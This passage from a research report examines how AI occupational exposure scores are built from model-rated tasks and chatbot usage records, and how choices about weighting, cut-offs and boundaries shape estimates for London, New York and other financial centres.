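| Financial clerks | 0.24 |
| Business operations specialists | 0.24 |
| Financial specialists | 0.23 |
| Lawyers, judges and related workers | 0.17 |
| Top executives | 0.11 |

Financial clerks and financial specialists score almost the same, so these scores don't distinguish a bank's back office from its professionals any better than most of the capability ratings do. Across all occupations, the scores have a correlation of 0.73 with those of Eloundou and colleagues but only 0.13 with wages. Many sales and customer service jobs have high scores but don't pay well.

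Tomlinson and colleagues also found that AI was relatively more likely to perform activities itself in business and financial operations, and to assist in physical jobs. They add that such automation need not lead to job losses. Cash machines automated a core task of bank tellers, but the number of tellers rose because branches became cheaper to open.

The Copilot data are also old. In 2024 the chatbot was relatively poor at data analysis, which is a large part of an analyst's job. Tomlinson and colleagues point to a follow-up that uses early 2026 data from Microsoft 365 Copilot. That version is built into Word and Excel, and its data should cover more office work than data from a free chatbot.

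Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) mapped 15 million interactions with Google's AI products to more than 800 occupations in Google's first study of this kind, published in July. TechInformed reports that use appeared in 68% of occupations, but that in the median occupation with any recorded use, only 21% of tasks passed Google's threshold. Axios' *Google* (2026) reports that fewer than 10% of Gemini interactions seemed aimed at automating non-routine mental work, and that Anthropic had found more automation. Some of that difference may be because programmers make up so much of Claude's use.

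### Whose conversations count

Computing and mathematical occupations account for 32% of consumer conversations with Claude and 52% of those through the API, but only 3.4% of US employment. In *Who Uses AI?*, Yin and Ogut (2026) argue that scores based on these conversations mix up what AI can do for an occupation with how many of its workers use the platform.

To test how much this matters, they ran the same employment analysis with ten sets of scores, eight based on Claude data and two on Copilot data. The analysis used 13.1 million survey records of American workers from 2015 to 2024. In all ten cases, employment after 2022 fell slightly in more exposed occupations relative to less exposed ones, but the largest estimated fall was 1.9 times the smallest. A one-standard-deviation rise in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 0.12 percentage points using the earliest Claude.ai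 data and 0.22 points using the latest, although the employment records were the same.

Yin and Ogut rebuilt Massenkoff and McCrory's score twice, once from consumer conversations and once from API conversations. The consumer version showed a statistically significant loss of employment, while the API version showed a gain too small to distinguish from zero. Both channels run on the same models and use the same task classifier, so Yin and Ogut attribute the change from a loss to a gain to the difference in users.

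They then tried to correct for the mix of users by dividing each occupation's score by the ratio of its share of conversations to its share of employment. The estimated employment effect shrank by 42% with the Copilot scores and by 93% with Massenkoff and McCrory's. Customer service representatives, office clerks and cashiers replaced statistical assistants, programmers and actuaries among the most exposed occupations.

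This correction probably goes too far. Yin and Ogut describe Massenkoff and McCrory's score as weighted by conversation shares, but under the published rule, a task's volume stops mattering once it reaches 100 uses. Programmers' heavy use of Claude therefore affects their score mainly by helping their rarer tasks reach that number. Dividing by conversation share also raises the score of any occupation with many workers and few conversations, even if AI can do little of its work, which may be why cashiers rank at the top. The sensitivity to the choice of platform is harder to dismiss, because it appears before any correction.

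Matching conversations to tasks causes a different problem. Yin and Ogut cite Bick and colleagues' finding that more than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were matched to "Edit written materials or documents". Only 1.6% of workers are in occupations that list this task. If a solicitor asks a chatbot to tidy up a contract clause, the conversation could raise the estimated exposure of editors but not of solicitors.

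### What the records miss in a bank

A bank may run a model inside its own systems, or buy a research or compliance tool from a specialist supplier. Neither Claude.ai nor a free version of Copilot would record that use. Anthropic's API data could include a supplier's tool that runs on Claude, but only if the tool sends its requests directly to Anthropic and not through another company's cloud service. Mouchel and colleagues say that one platform's records may understate AI use by groups such as legal professionals, who rely on services made for their field. The same is probably true of many traders and fund managers.

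Only 7.6% of the tasks that Mouchel and colleagues could match to the Claude data score above zero. The rest score zero, and they include tasks that AI can't do, tasks that people do with another company's product, and tasks with 99 recorded uses. Because a zero isn't always evidence of low capability, Mouchel and colleagues give many of the zeros less weight when they calibrate their index.

The records can also overstate use within finance, because Anthropic can't tell for certain what job a user has. It found that requests for investment advice and Claude Code sessions about quantitative trading both become more common at weekends, which suggests that many of these users are amateurs. The measure is meant to leave out personal use, but someone building a trading program at home could look a lot like a professional and might raise the score of an occupation they don't work in.

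A high score is therefore better evidence than a low one. The 67% for data entry keyers shows that people, not necessarily data entry keyers themselves, already hand over much of this work to Claude. A zero for a task in a bank's back office could mean that no one uses AI for it or that a private system already does all of it. Yin and Ogut note that workers displaced by AI also drop out of usage data, so a bank that replaced its reconciliation clerks with in-house software might make the occupation look less exposed.

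## From task ratings to an occupation's score

Capability ratings and usage records both give a number for each task, such as matching ledger entries. A typical occupation has about twenty tasks, so researchers have to combine these numbers to estimate how exposed a clerk or an analyst is. They must decide how much to count a speed-up that depends on extra software, and how much weight to give each task.

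### One analyst, three scores

Most indices based on the halving test use the same formula. A task labelled E0 has a value of 0, and a task labelled E1 has a value of 1. E2 and E3, the labels for integration-dependent exposure, have a value called δ (delta), which researchers can set anywhere from 0 to 1. The occupation's score is a weighted sum over all its tasks:

score = Σ (task's share of working time × value of its label)

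Suppose an analyst spends 30% of the week on E1 tasks such as drafting notes, 40% on E2 tasks such as updating forecasts from the bank's own database, and 30% on E0 tasks such as meeting company managers. The score is then 0.3 + 0.4δ.

| δ | Credit for speed-ups that need extra software | Analyst's score | Above 0.5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 0.3 | No |
| 0.5 | Half | 0.5 | Exactly on the line |
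| 1 | Full | 0.7 | Yes |

The analyst's work is the same in every row. Eloundou and colleagues published scores for all three values of δ, and later studies mostly use the middle one.

Headlines usually count the workers in occupations that score above some cut-off, often 0.5. At the usual δ, this analyst scores exactly 0.5, which counts as exposed if the rule is "at least 0.5" but not if it is "more than 0.5". If 1% of the analyst's time moved from E0 to E2 tasks, the score would rise to 0.505, and every analyst in the country would count as exposed under either rule. The choice of cut-off matters just as much. In the best-known results of the 2023 study, which Cohere quotes, 80% of US workers had at least 10% of their tasks exposed, but only 19% had at least 50%.

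A score of 0.5 can also describe very different jobs. In one, AI could speed up every task, but only after the employer buys the right software. In another, a chatbot could already speed up half the work and would never help with the rest.

### How much δ matters

Mouchel and colleagues at MIT built an index to test how much choices like these change the results. Seven open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, rated 18,796 pairs of occupations and tasks from O\*NET. The researchers kept the halving test but updated the rubric for 2026. The imagined worker now has an AI agent that can browse the web and use ordinary office software with the worker's logins. The agent has no custom connection to the employer's databases, so tasks that need one still count as E2.

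Each model rated every task twice. In one run it received only the job and task descriptions. In the other it also received what the researchers call context: up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, survey answers about working conditions in the occupation, and an instruction to split the task into parts and base the label on the part that takes the most time.

The researchers then combined the seven ratings in two ways. One was a simple average. The other, which they call calibration, was a weighted average, with weights chosen to match recorded use of Claude as closely as possible. The table shows how many million US workers are in occupations scoring above 0.5 under each combination, with δ set to 0.5. Under the 2023 GPT-4 scores, which serve as the benchmark, the count is 36.2 million.

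| | Simple average | Calibrated to Claude use |
|---|---|---|
| Without context | 69.0 | 49.9 |
| With context | 39.0 | 30.1 |

Adding context therefore removes 30 million workers from the exposed group in the uncalibrated version. The design can't separate the effects of the passages, the survey answers and the instruction, because the run without context left out all three.

Calibration lowers the count because most tasks have a usage score of zero, so the models that give the lowest ratings fit best. Alibaba's Qwen3 gets 51% of the weight, and two other models get none. Mouchel and colleagues point this out and recommend the uncalibrated version for measuring what AI can do.

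They also recalculated the counts for different values of δ. The counts are again in millions of US workers in occupations scoring above 0.5, and both versions of the new index include context.

| δ | 2023 benchmark | New index, uncalibrated | New index, calibrated |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 | 13.9 | 8.6 |
| 0.25 | 10.5 | 23.9 | 16.8 |
| 0.5 | 36.2 | 39.0 | 30.1 |
| 0.75 | 61.5 | 46.0 | 38.0 |
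| 1 | 74.1 | 48.7 | 45.0 |

The benchmark count rises more than thirteenfold from the top row to the bottom, and the calibrated count about fivefold. The benchmark is more sensitive to δ because GPT-4 labelled 41% of tasks E2 or E3 in 2023, while the new models, given context, used those labels for only 12% to 24%. Six of the seven new models also used E1 more often than GPT-4 did. Most of the disagreement is therefore about hypothetical software. The calibrated index gives a higher count of exposed workers than the benchmark when δ is 0 and a lower one when δ is 0.5 or more.

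Mouchel and colleagues call δ a normative choice that no data can settle. This is true of a single value for every purpose, but evidence can help in choosing a value for a specific one. A bank planning next year's hiring can find out which systems its AI tools will be connected to by then. A government planning retraining over ten years has good reason to set δ close to 1, since firms will have time to build the missing connections.

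Some evidence suggests that the new labels are better than the old ones. Among tasks that the benchmark already treats as feasible for AI, it ranks a task with recorded Claude use above one without it only 54% of the time (counting ties as half), barely better than the 50% expected by chance. The versions of the new index do so 64% to 67% of the time. But the calibrated version rates almost a quarter of the tasks that people use Claude for as unexposed. Many of these involve some drafting or record-keeping within work that mostly has to happen in person, so AI can be useful without halving the total time. No human has independently checked the labels, and the models that produced them are much smaller than the systems whose abilities they were rating.

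### Why legal and financial work moved up

With δ at 0.5, the calibrated index is lower than the benchmark in 20 of 22 US occupational groups. The exceptions are legal occupations, which rise from 0.49 to 0.60, and business and financial operations, which rise from 0.52 to 0.55.

A task that moves from E2 to E1 adds half its time share to the occupation's score, and one that moves from E2 to E0 subtracts half. Across all occupations, 41% of the benchmark's E2 tasks fell to E0 and 18% rose to E1, so most groups ended up with lower scores.

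Legal and financial jobs contain many of the tasks whose ratings rose. Research and document work often needed hypothetical software under the 2023 rubric, but an agent can now do much of it directly. Preparing legal briefs moved up to E1, as did analysing competitors' prices, which market research analysts do. Ratings fell for tasks that depend on being present in person. Presenting a case to a jury and negotiating a bargaining agreement both dropped to E0. The score for paralegals rose from 0.53 to 0.86, while the score for court reporters, who have to work in real time, fell from 0.96 to 0.21.

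The method probably accounts for some of the rise. Calibration favours the work that Claude's users do, and many of them are knowledge workers. The news passages come mainly from business and technology outlets, which write more about AI in offices than on building sites. Mouchel and colleagues find that context and calibration both shift exposure towards better-paid work. Among the best-paid fifth of workers, the share in occupations scoring above 0.5 rises from 34.2% in the benchmark to 38.4% in the calibrated index. Among the lowest-paid fifth, it falls from 4.7% to 0.5%.

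Office and administrative support, which includes most of a bank's clerks, has one of the largest falls. Someone using this index instead of the benchmark would therefore worry more about a bank's lawyers and analysts and less about its back office.

### How much each task counts

The formula also requires the share of time workers spend on each task, which O\*NET doesn't record. In its surveys, people report whether they do a task and, if so, how often. Bouquet and Sheffi (2026), in *Measuring the Intensive Margin of Work*, convert these answers into time shares, which the MIT index uses. They count an hourly task as 2,080 occurrences a year, a daily task as 260, and rarer tasks as between 1 and 104. They average these counts across the workers surveyed, then divide each task's average by the total for the occupation.

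Weighting tasks by how often they occur gives correct time shares only if every task takes equally long. Suppose an analyst spends 15 minutes answering a routine query every working day and eight hours building a valuation model 24 times a year. The queries account for 92% of the times the analyst does either task, but only 25% of the hours. If the queries are rated E1 and the valuations E0, the analyst's score is 0.92 when tasks are weighted by occurrences and 0.25 when they are weighted by hours.

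Bouquet and Sheffi acknowledge that their shares may give too little weight to rare, long pieces of work. When they assumed that non-routine tasks take twice as long as routine ones, the original shares still explained 86% of the variation in the new ones. When they assumed five times as long, the figure fell to 56%. They think durations are unlikely to differ by more than a factor of ten. Durations in the invented example differ by a factor of 32, which seems plausible for professionals who move between emails and long reports. The shares are probably more reliable for clerks, whose tasks tend to be short and frequent.

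The simplest alternative is to count all tasks equally. Eloundou and colleagues did this in some of their work, and elsewhere gave an occupation's core tasks twice the weight of its supplementary ones. Equal weighting doesn't reflect how much of the work in most jobs is concentrated in a few tasks. Bouquet and Sheffi estimate that the three largest tasks take up 31% of the work in the average occupation. The median occupation has 19 tasks, so equal weighting would give any three of them a combined weight of about 16%.

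The choice could easily change how the analyst from the first example is classified. If two of the job's ten tasks are E1, three are E2 and five are E0, the score with equal weights is 0.35 instead of 0.5. The British index by Henseke and colleagues avoids some of this problem because its weights come from workers.

Researchers can also weight tasks by pay rather than time. Using the 2023 labels, Bouquet and Sheffi find that E2 tasks account for 42% of work in the US but 51% of the wage bill. Unexposed tasks account for 43% of work and 34% of wages, and E1 tasks for about 15% of both. In a highly paid financial centre, exposure would therefore probably look larger when measured by pay than by jobs, and the result would depend even more on δ.

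### The ILO's four levels

The ILO, whose ratings underlie the London estimates, counts all tasks equally because the international classification doesn't record how important each one is. Dwan-O'Reilly explains that the ILO then calculates the mean of each occupation's task scores and their spread, meaning how much they differ.

The standard deviation of task scores can distinguish occupations with the same mean. For example, one occupation might have ten tasks that each have an automation score of 0.5, while another has five tasks that score 0.9 and five that score 0.1. Both have a mean of 0.5, but the standard deviation is 0 for the first and 0.4 for the second. In the second occupation, AI could do half the tasks almost entirely and would barely help with the others.

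The ILO uses the two numbers to sort occupations into four levels of exposure, with the rest below them. Dwan-O'Reilly applied the levels to British occupations, including these from financial centres:

| Level | Mean | Spread | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | High | Low | Brokers, bookkeepers and payroll staff, finance officers, pensions and insurance clerks |
| 3 | Fairly high | High | Accountants, investment analysts, insurance underwriters, programmers, bank clerks |
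| 2 | Moderate | High | Management consultants, cyber security professionals, financial accounts managers |
| 1 | Low | High | Legal associate professionals |
| Limited exposure | Low | Low to moderate | Solicitors, financial managers and directors, chief executives |

Of 412 British occupations, 16 are at Level 4, 34 at Level 3, 47 at Level 2 and 23 at Level 1. Level 4 jobs are considered the easiest to automate, because AI could do most of their tasks. At the lower levels, the ILO expects AI mostly to help workers.

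Solicitors have limited exposure in the ILO's ratings, but legal work scores 0.60 in the MIT index. The figures cover different countries and groupings, but they probably differ mainly because the ILO's raters judged potential for automation rather than time saved. A solicitor who drafts a contract in half the time with AI still has to check and answer for every clause. The MIT index is therefore the better guide to whether a law firm will need fewer hours of work, while the ILO's levels show more about whether it could do without solicitors altogether.

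### Do unexposed tasks protect jobs?

The levels are based on the idea that essential tasks AI can't do are bottlenecks. A person has to stay to do them, so the job changes but survives. This is a good argument that the occupation will survive, but a much weaker one that everyone in it will keep their job.

Suppose a bank employs ten of the analysts who spend 30% of their time on E1 tasks, 40% on E2 tasks and 30% on E0 tasks, and that it needs the same amount of analysis as before. The number of analysts it needs depends on what AI does with the exposed work:

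| What AI does | Work left, as a share of the original | Analysts needed |
|---|---|---|
| Halves the time on E1 tasks | 85% | 8.5 |
| Halves the time on E1 and E2 tasks | 65% | 6.5 |
| Does all E1 and E2 tasks without help | 30% | 3 |

The meetings with company managers remain a bottleneck in every row. Even in the last row, the bank still needs analysts, but only three. Dwan-O'Reilly calls this headcount compression and notes that higher demand can offset it. In the second row, demand for analysis would have to rise by about 54% to keep all ten analysts busy.

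How much a bottleneck protects each worker depends on whether the employer can combine the unexposed tasks into fewer jobs. A company with one accountant still needs someone to do those tasks, unless it moves to part-time or outside help, while a bank with 200 analysts can divide the meetings among fewer people. Combining tasks is harder if each analyst covers a different industry, or if the meetings only go well because the analyst also built the forecast. But large employers with many people in the same role are common in financial centres, so bottlenecks may protect individual workers less there than in small firms elsewhere.

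AI may also remove the bottleneck later by becoming good at the last few tasks. The spread of the task scores would then shrink, and a Level 3 occupation could become Level 4. The ILO's levels reflect what AI could do in early 2025, when agents could handle less office work than they can now.

### The IMF's complementarity adjustment

Economists at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) approached the same problem by building a complementarity index, which estimates how likely AI is to assist the people in an occupation rather than replace them. According to Dwan-O'Reilly, it covers features such as contact with people, responsibility, autonomy and varied physical conditions. *Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* adds that the inputs come from O\*NET's ratings of working conditions and its Job Zones, which group occupations by the education, training and experience they require.

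The IMF economists combine this index with the ability-based exposure scores of Felten and colleagues. A solicitor and a data entry clerk may both be highly exposed, but the solicitor meets clients and is responsible for the advice, so the adjustment lowers the solicitor's estimated risk of replacement relative to the clerk's. Economists in the Irish government used the two measures to sort occupations into four groups, of which the group with high exposure and low complementarity is the most worrying.

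The adjustment relies on judgement at nearly every step. The ratings of working conditions come from surveys, but economists decided which conditions count as protection and how much each matters. Dwan-O'Reilly describes this family of methods as assumption-heavy and sensitive to such choices. Including Job Zones is especially questionable because it treats long training as a reason to expect AI to help, so the finding that AI complements highly educated professionals is partly built into the index.

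Responsibility may also protect fewer people than the index implies. A partner at an accountancy firm has to sign off an audit, but the trainees who check the invoices don't. Both may count as accountants, in which case they get the same occupation-level score. If AI checked the invoices, responsibility for the audit might protect the partner's job but not the trainees' jobs.

Leaving out the adjustment also involves an assumption, that client contact and legal responsibility make no difference. It seems reasonable to use the index to identify jobs where replacement would be difficult, but its exact values deserve much less trust because they aren't based on observations of which jobs survived the arrival of AI.

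### Exposure to AI or just desk work?

Better weights and adjustments can't fix a score that measures something other than exposure to AI. Rai tested for this problem by comparing three exposure measures with indices of cognitive and manual ability across 773 US occupations.

| Correlation with | Felten and colleagues | Eloundou and colleagues | Webb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive ability | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.13 |
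| Manual ability | −0.91 | −0.83 | not reported |
| Routine task intensity | −0.33 | −0.30 | not reported |

The first two measures also have a correlation of 0.86 with each other. Felten's index draws on at least ten AI applications, but a single factor accounts for about 88% of the variation among them. So the index mostly measures one thing, which Rai argues is how much thinking a job requires. Both measures are higher in better-paid jobs, but when Rai compares occupations with similar cognitive content, the better-paid ones score lower.

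*Dull, Dirty, Dangerous?* similarly reports that jobs with higher exposure tend to have less unpleasant and less hazardous working conditions. Accounting for physical demands, such as climbing and standing, shrinks the relationship between these conditions and the Eloundou scores by almost three quarters.

The scores could still be valid. Language models mostly do cognitive work, so a valid measure of exposure to them should give cognitive jobs higher scores. Webb's patent-based scores avoid the overlap, but they are almost unrelated to the other two measures, and Rai hasn't tested whether they capture AI exposure any better.

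The overlap is a bigger problem in studies that use the scores to explain changes in employment. If the score largely measures desk work, anything else that affected desk jobs after ChatGPT appeared will look like an effect of AI. Higher interest rates, for instance, could have reduced hiring at banks and software firms more than at restaurants. The wages of exposed and unexposed jobs diverged even before ChatGPT, which is often taken as evidence of AI's influence. Rai finds that this divergence almost disappears after controlling for cognitive content.

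Rai therefore recommends that studies control for it. But if AI affects jobs precisely through their cognitive tasks, the control will also remove some of AI's real effect. A result that survives the control is more convincing, but if the result disappears, AI may still have had an effect. Reporting results with and without the control would let readers see how much the findings depend on it.

The scores are also a poor guide to which jobs have shrunk. In a newsletter on the US labour market, Levanon compared the Felten and Eloundou measures with official data on employment changes. One had a correlation of +0.28 with employment growth and the other +0.05, but a measure of displacement should have a clearly negative correlation. Clerical and sales jobs fell sharply, while much professional and managerial work grew faster. Levanon concludes that the measures are broken. A milder reading is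 that they measure exposure, as intended, and that AI could have helped many exposed professionals without reducing their numbers.

Researchers can avoid much of the confusion between AI exposure and desk work by comparing office jobs only with one another. This comparison is also more useful for a bank, where nearly everyone works at a desk. But the models' task ratings differ most in how they rank office jobs against each other, so researchers should check whether their results hold with more than one set of scores.

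## From occupation scores to a city's exposure

To calculate a city's exposure, researchers average the scores of its occupations, weighted by how many people work in each:

city's exposure = Σ (occupation's share of local jobs × occupation's score)

Many studies replace each occupation's score with 1 if it passes a cut-off and with 0 if it doesn't. The result is the share of workers in exposed occupations, which is easier to put in a headline. The invented example below compares the two versions for a financial centre and a factory town, with a cut-off of 0.5.

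| | Score | Financial centre | Factory town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professionals | 0.55 | 50% of jobs | 20% of jobs |
| Clerks | 0.60 | 10% of jobs | 10% of jobs |
| Shop, care and manual workers | 0.20 | 40% of jobs | 70% of jobs |
| Average score | | 0.42 | 0.31 |
| Workers above the cut-off | | 60% | 30% |

The financial centre is about a third more exposed than the town by average score, and twice as exposed by headcount. If raters lowered the professionals' score from 0.55 to 0.45, the share of the centre's workers counted as exposed would fall from 60% to 10%, the same as the town's, but the centre's average score would fall only to about 0.37.

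Counts of exposed jobs in financial centres are especially sensitive to how an index scores individual occupations, because so many people there work in a few professions. Law firms, for instance, provide about 8% of the Square Mile's jobs. Indices give solicitors different scores, and a change in how one index scores legal work could move the share of the district's jobs counted as exposed by up to eight percentage points.

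### Which jobs belong to the city

Someone who lives in Kent and works at a bank in Canary Wharf counts towards London if researchers go by workplace, and towards the South East if they go by home address. Dwan-O'Reilly goes by workplace, which makes sense for a question about the financial centre. But the resulting London figure doesn't show how much of the lost pay would affect commuter towns outside the city if banks cut jobs.

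A city's estimated exposure also depends on where its boundary is drawn. Financial services provide a third of the jobs in the Square Mile but only 7.2% of those in London as a whole, so a narrow boundary makes a financial centre look more exposed. International comparisons often mix different kinds of area. The OECD's regional data treat Greater London as a region but use whole states for the US, so the figures for New York include Buffalo and the Adirondacks.

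All of these estimates also assume that an occupation involves the same work everywhere. An accountant at a bank's head office gets the same score as one who does the books for a small-town builder. Differences in estimated exposure between cities therefore come entirely from their mix of jobs. Dwan-O'Reilly notes that the ILO's method, on which the London estimates rely, misses differences in seniority and specialisation within an occupation. Head offices probably have more senior and specialised staff, but they also employ many trainees who do routine drafting and checking, so the usual scores could be too high or too low for a financial centre.

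Converting between classifications adds more error. Dwan-O'Reilly matched the 2020 version of the UK's occupational codes to the 2010 version, then matched those to the international codes the ILO uses. One British occupation often corresponds to several international ones. Programmers and software developers correspond to five, which range from Level 2 to Level 4 on the ILO's four-level scale. The two closest matches are at Level 3, so the British occupation gets Level 3. When the matches conflicted, Dwan-O'Reilly reviewed the task descriptions, checked other British and Irish scores, and made a judgement. The Office for National Statistics developed the conversion tables for a research project and doesn't offer them as official guidance.

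This crosswalk is too imprecise to transfer exact scores, so it transfers only exposure levels. The study therefore provides a headcount for London but no average score. The headcount changes more than an average would when an occupation crosses the threshold between two levels.

Sample size limits how finely researchers can divide a city's workforce. The worker counts come from Britain's Annual Population Survey, a household survey that may include only a handful of London's actuaries or insurance underwriters in a single year. Dwan-O'Reilly pooled the surveys from 2022 to 2024 to get larger samples but still left out some industries, including agriculture and utilities. Pooling makes the estimates steadier but less current, and they don't reflect any hiring or firing since 2024.

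### How London reaches 46%

By this method, about 2.4 million people, or at least 46% of London's workers, are in an occupation at one of the ILO's four exposure levels, compared with 38% across the UK. About 6% of London's workers (313,000) are at Level 4, where AI could automate most tasks, and 14% (748,000) are at Level 3. About a quarter are at Levels 1 and 2.

The 46% includes taxi drivers and shop assistants, who are at Level 1, but not solicitors, chief executives or financial managers. The top two levels, which cover about a fifth of London's workers, are more useful for questions about displacement in finance.

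The percentages are also safer to use than the headcounts. If 2.4 million is 46% of the survey's total, that total is about 5.2 million workers, well below the 6.4 million jobs in the figures Chen uses. The survey counts people and the other source counts jobs, and their coverage also differs. Applying 46% to the larger number would overstate the study's count of exposed workers by about half a million.

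In finance and insurance, 77% of London's workers are exposed, the same share as in information and communication. But finance has a higher proportion near the top of the scale, with 35% at Level 3 and 11% at Level 4. In information and communication, the largest group (37%) is at Level 2, and 32% are at Level 3. Banks and insurers therefore have a larger share of jobs that AI could mostly automate than technology firms do.

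Most of London's Level 4 jobs aren't in finance. If 11% of the industry's 459,000 jobs are at that level, finance has about 50,000 of them. Health and education, two of the least exposed industries, together have almost 43,000. Administrative staff make up nearly 90% of London's Level 4 workers, and they work in hospitals, universities and councils as well as banks.

Finance explains little of the gap in exposure between London and the rest of the country. It has 7.2% of London's jobs and an exposure of 77%, so it contributes about 5.5 percentage points to London's overall exposure of 46%. Without finance, London's exposure would still be about 44%. Much of the gap comes from technology, professional services and office work in other industries, although many law and accounting firms would have less work if the banks left.

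### Who is exposed, and where

Younger workers are more exposed. In London, 52% of workers aged 16 to 29 are in exposed occupations, compared with 47% of those aged 30 to 49 and 39% of those aged 50 and over. About a quarter of the youngest group are at Levels 3 and 4. Dwan-O'Reilly attributes the age gap mostly to education, since younger people are more likely to have degrees and to enter professional and digital jobs.

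The real age gap in exposure may be wider, because everyone in an occupation gets the same level and younger staff probably do more of the routine work.

Men and women in London have similar overall exposure, but 8% of women work in Level 4 jobs, compared with 4% of men. Women hold 45% of all jobs but almost 60% of Level 4 jobs, because they are more likely than men to work in administration.

Exposure is highest towards both ends of the pay range. Level 4 jobs cluster between the 10th and 30th percentiles of earnings, where many clerical workers are. Workers between about the 70th and 90th percentiles are mostly exposed at Levels 2 and 3. They are professionals whose work includes some tasks that AI could automate and some that it couldn't. A bank employs both groups, so the same technology could threaten its payroll clerks' jobs while making its analysts more productive.

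The split by education is similar. Among graduates, 51% are in exposed occupations but only 5% are at Level 4, compared with 9% of workers whose highest qualification is A-levels. Among Asian workers, 53% are exposed, compared with 47% of White workers and 34% of Black workers. Dwan-O'Reilly links these differences to long-standing patterns in who gets which jobs.

Dwan-O'Reilly compares groups of boroughs within London. Those in and around the central business district have most of the exposed workers at every level, as expected given the number of offices there. Exposure rates are broadly similar across the rest of the city, and some parts of it have more than their share of Level 4 workers. Every borough has a town hall, schools and surgeries that need clerks, while large professional employers cluster in the centre.

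### Why the OECD's figure is 77%

Press reports in July 2026 gave much higher figures for London, between three in four and four in five workers. The reports covered the OECD's *Employment Outlook* for 2026, in which Barreto, Hijzen and colleagues write that exposure ranges from about 16% of workers in some regions to more than 70% in others.

These estimates come from an earlier report, the OECD's *Beyond automation* (2024), which puts Greater London's exposure at 77%, the highest of any region in the 36 countries it covers. The lowest is 16%, in the Mexican state of Guerrero.

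The OECD built two measures of exposure from the 2023 task labels of Eloundou and colleagues. Exposure "now" counts only tasks that a chatbot like ChatGPT 3.5 could speed up by itself (δ = 0). Exposure "now or in the near future" also fully counts tasks that would need extra software (δ = 1). Under both measures, an occupation is highly exposed if AI could halve the time needed for more than half of its tasks.

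Across the OECD, about 1% of workers are highly exposed now and 39% are highly exposed now or in the near future. London's figure of 77% includes both current and near-future exposure.

| | Dwan-O'Reilly | OECD |
|---|---|---|
| Question about each task | How far could AI automate it? | Could AI halve the time it takes? |
| AI system considered | Generative AI of early 2025 | ChatGPT 3.5, plus software that others could build on such models |
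| When an occupation counts | It reaches any of the ILO's four levels, which depend on the average and spread of its task scores | More than half of its tasks are exposed |
| Workers counted | People working in London, 2022–2024 | Employment in Greater London, 2023 |
| London | 46% | 77% |
| Comparison | UK: 38% | OECD: 39% |

The OECD's total is higher than the ILO's because it counts a task as exposed if AI can simply save time on it, which is a much easier test to meet. Its cut-off for occupations appears stricter, though, since an occupation can reach the ILO's Level 1 even when most of its tasks are unexposed.

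The credit for extra software probably makes a large difference. In Mouchel and colleagues' recalculation of the 2023 scores for the US, giving half credit instead of full credit cut the number of workers in jobs scoring above 0.5 by about half. A similar fall in London would bring the OECD's figure below 46%, but the fall might be smaller there because more people have jobs scoring well above 0.5.

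The OECD's measure also doesn't distinguish much within finance, because it puts almost 97% of workers in the EU's financial and insurance industry in the highly exposed group. Dwan-O'Reilly's measure puts 23% of London's finance workers at limited exposure and spreads the rest over four levels.

The wording of the 2026 *Outlook* makes the figure easier to misread. In a footnote, Barreto and colleagues describe exposed tasks as ones that "can be done with Gen-AI", but under the original labels AI only has to halve the time a person needs for a task. A reader could easily conclude, wrongly, that the OECD estimated ChatGPT 3.5 could do most of the work of three quarters of Londoners. Under the OECD's "now" measure, hardly any workers are highly exposed.

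The estimate is less outdated than the reference to ChatGPT 3.5 suggests, because much of the "near future" software now exists. The share of London workers who could do much of their work far faster may therefore be closer to 77% than to 46%. The ILO's levels are more relevant to the narrower question of whose work AI could take over.

In both sources, London is unusually exposed by the standards of its country or its peers. This exposure is recent, according to the OECD. Its older measure, based on the technologies available at the end of 2021, counts an occupation as high-risk if more than a quarter of the skills and abilities it needs are highly automatable. Less than 1% of London's jobs met that standard, the lowest share of any OECD region, compared with a third of manufacturing jobs in a group of European countries. Regions that score high on the older measure tend to score low on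 the new one.

### Why New York ranks below San Jose

American estimates rank technology cities as more exposed to AI than New York, the country's main financial centre. Brookings, a Washington think tank, estimates in *The geography of generative AI's workforce impacts will likely differ* that 43% of workers in San Jose, California, could see AI change at least half of their tasks, compared with 31% in Las Vegas. It also lists New York, San Francisco and Washington among the highly exposed metropolitan areas.

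Both studies use the 2023 task labels, so San Jose's 43% seems low next to London's 77%. Differences in calculation probably explain much of the gap. According to its method note, Brookings multiplied each occupation's average exposure rating by its number of local workers and added up the results, which gives a city's average score, not the share of workers above a cut-off. So the 43% probably means that San Jose's average score is 0.43, and the sentence about half of workers' tasks describes a different calculation.

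Average exposure also varies less from place to place than the share of workers above a threshold, as in the example of the financial centre and the factory town. Brookings puts the average at 35% for highly urban counties and 30% for rural ones. That gap of five percentage points could have been much larger if the researchers had used the same data to count workers with scores above 0.5.

The scores also had to be matched to the job counts, even though both use American occupation codes. Eloundou and colleagues rated 858 occupations, some of them narrower than the groups in the official employment data, so Brookings averaged the ratings within each group. If this was a simple average, a rare specialism counts as much as a common one.

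Financial districts show up more clearly in figures for smaller areas. New York County (Manhattan) has an exposure of around 40% or more, in the same range as Santa Clara County in Silicon Valley (42.8%). The wider metropolitan area has a lower average because it also includes the home health aides, teachers and shop staff who serve its millions of residents.

*The political geography of AI exposure* (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026) presents a new Brookings county map using observed exposure, Anthropic's measure based on what people already use Claude for. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in the 2024 presidential election, and their exposure ranges from 14% to 19%. Manhattan, San Francisco and Santa Clara are among them. Massachusetts, New York, California and Washington, D.C. score between 13% and 17%, while the least exposed states, including Nevada and North Dakota,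 score 10% or 11%.

The levels are less than half those in the earlier map, but many of the same places rank highest. This is some evidence that the pattern doesn't depend entirely on what raters imagined in 2023, although observed exposure still relies partly on the 2023 labels. Manhattan's score may be too low relative to Santa Clara's, because Claude's records include so many programmers and exclude banks' private AI systems. Muro and colleagues also describe the figures as shares of workers, but they too calculated them by averaging occupation scores over local employment.

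Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of the job-search site, used job advertisements instead. It rated almost 2,900 workplace skills by how much generative AI could change the way people use them, and calculated the share of skills in each sector that could change in this way. It then weighted these national figures by the mix of advertisements in each of 386 metropolitan areas over the 12 months to May 2026.

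| Metropolitan area | Share of skills AI could substantially change |
|---|---|
| San Jose | 59% |
| Seattle | 57% |
| Washington, D.C. | 54% |
| San Francisco | 53% |
| Austin | 52% |
| New York | about 49% |
| Average of all areas | 44% |

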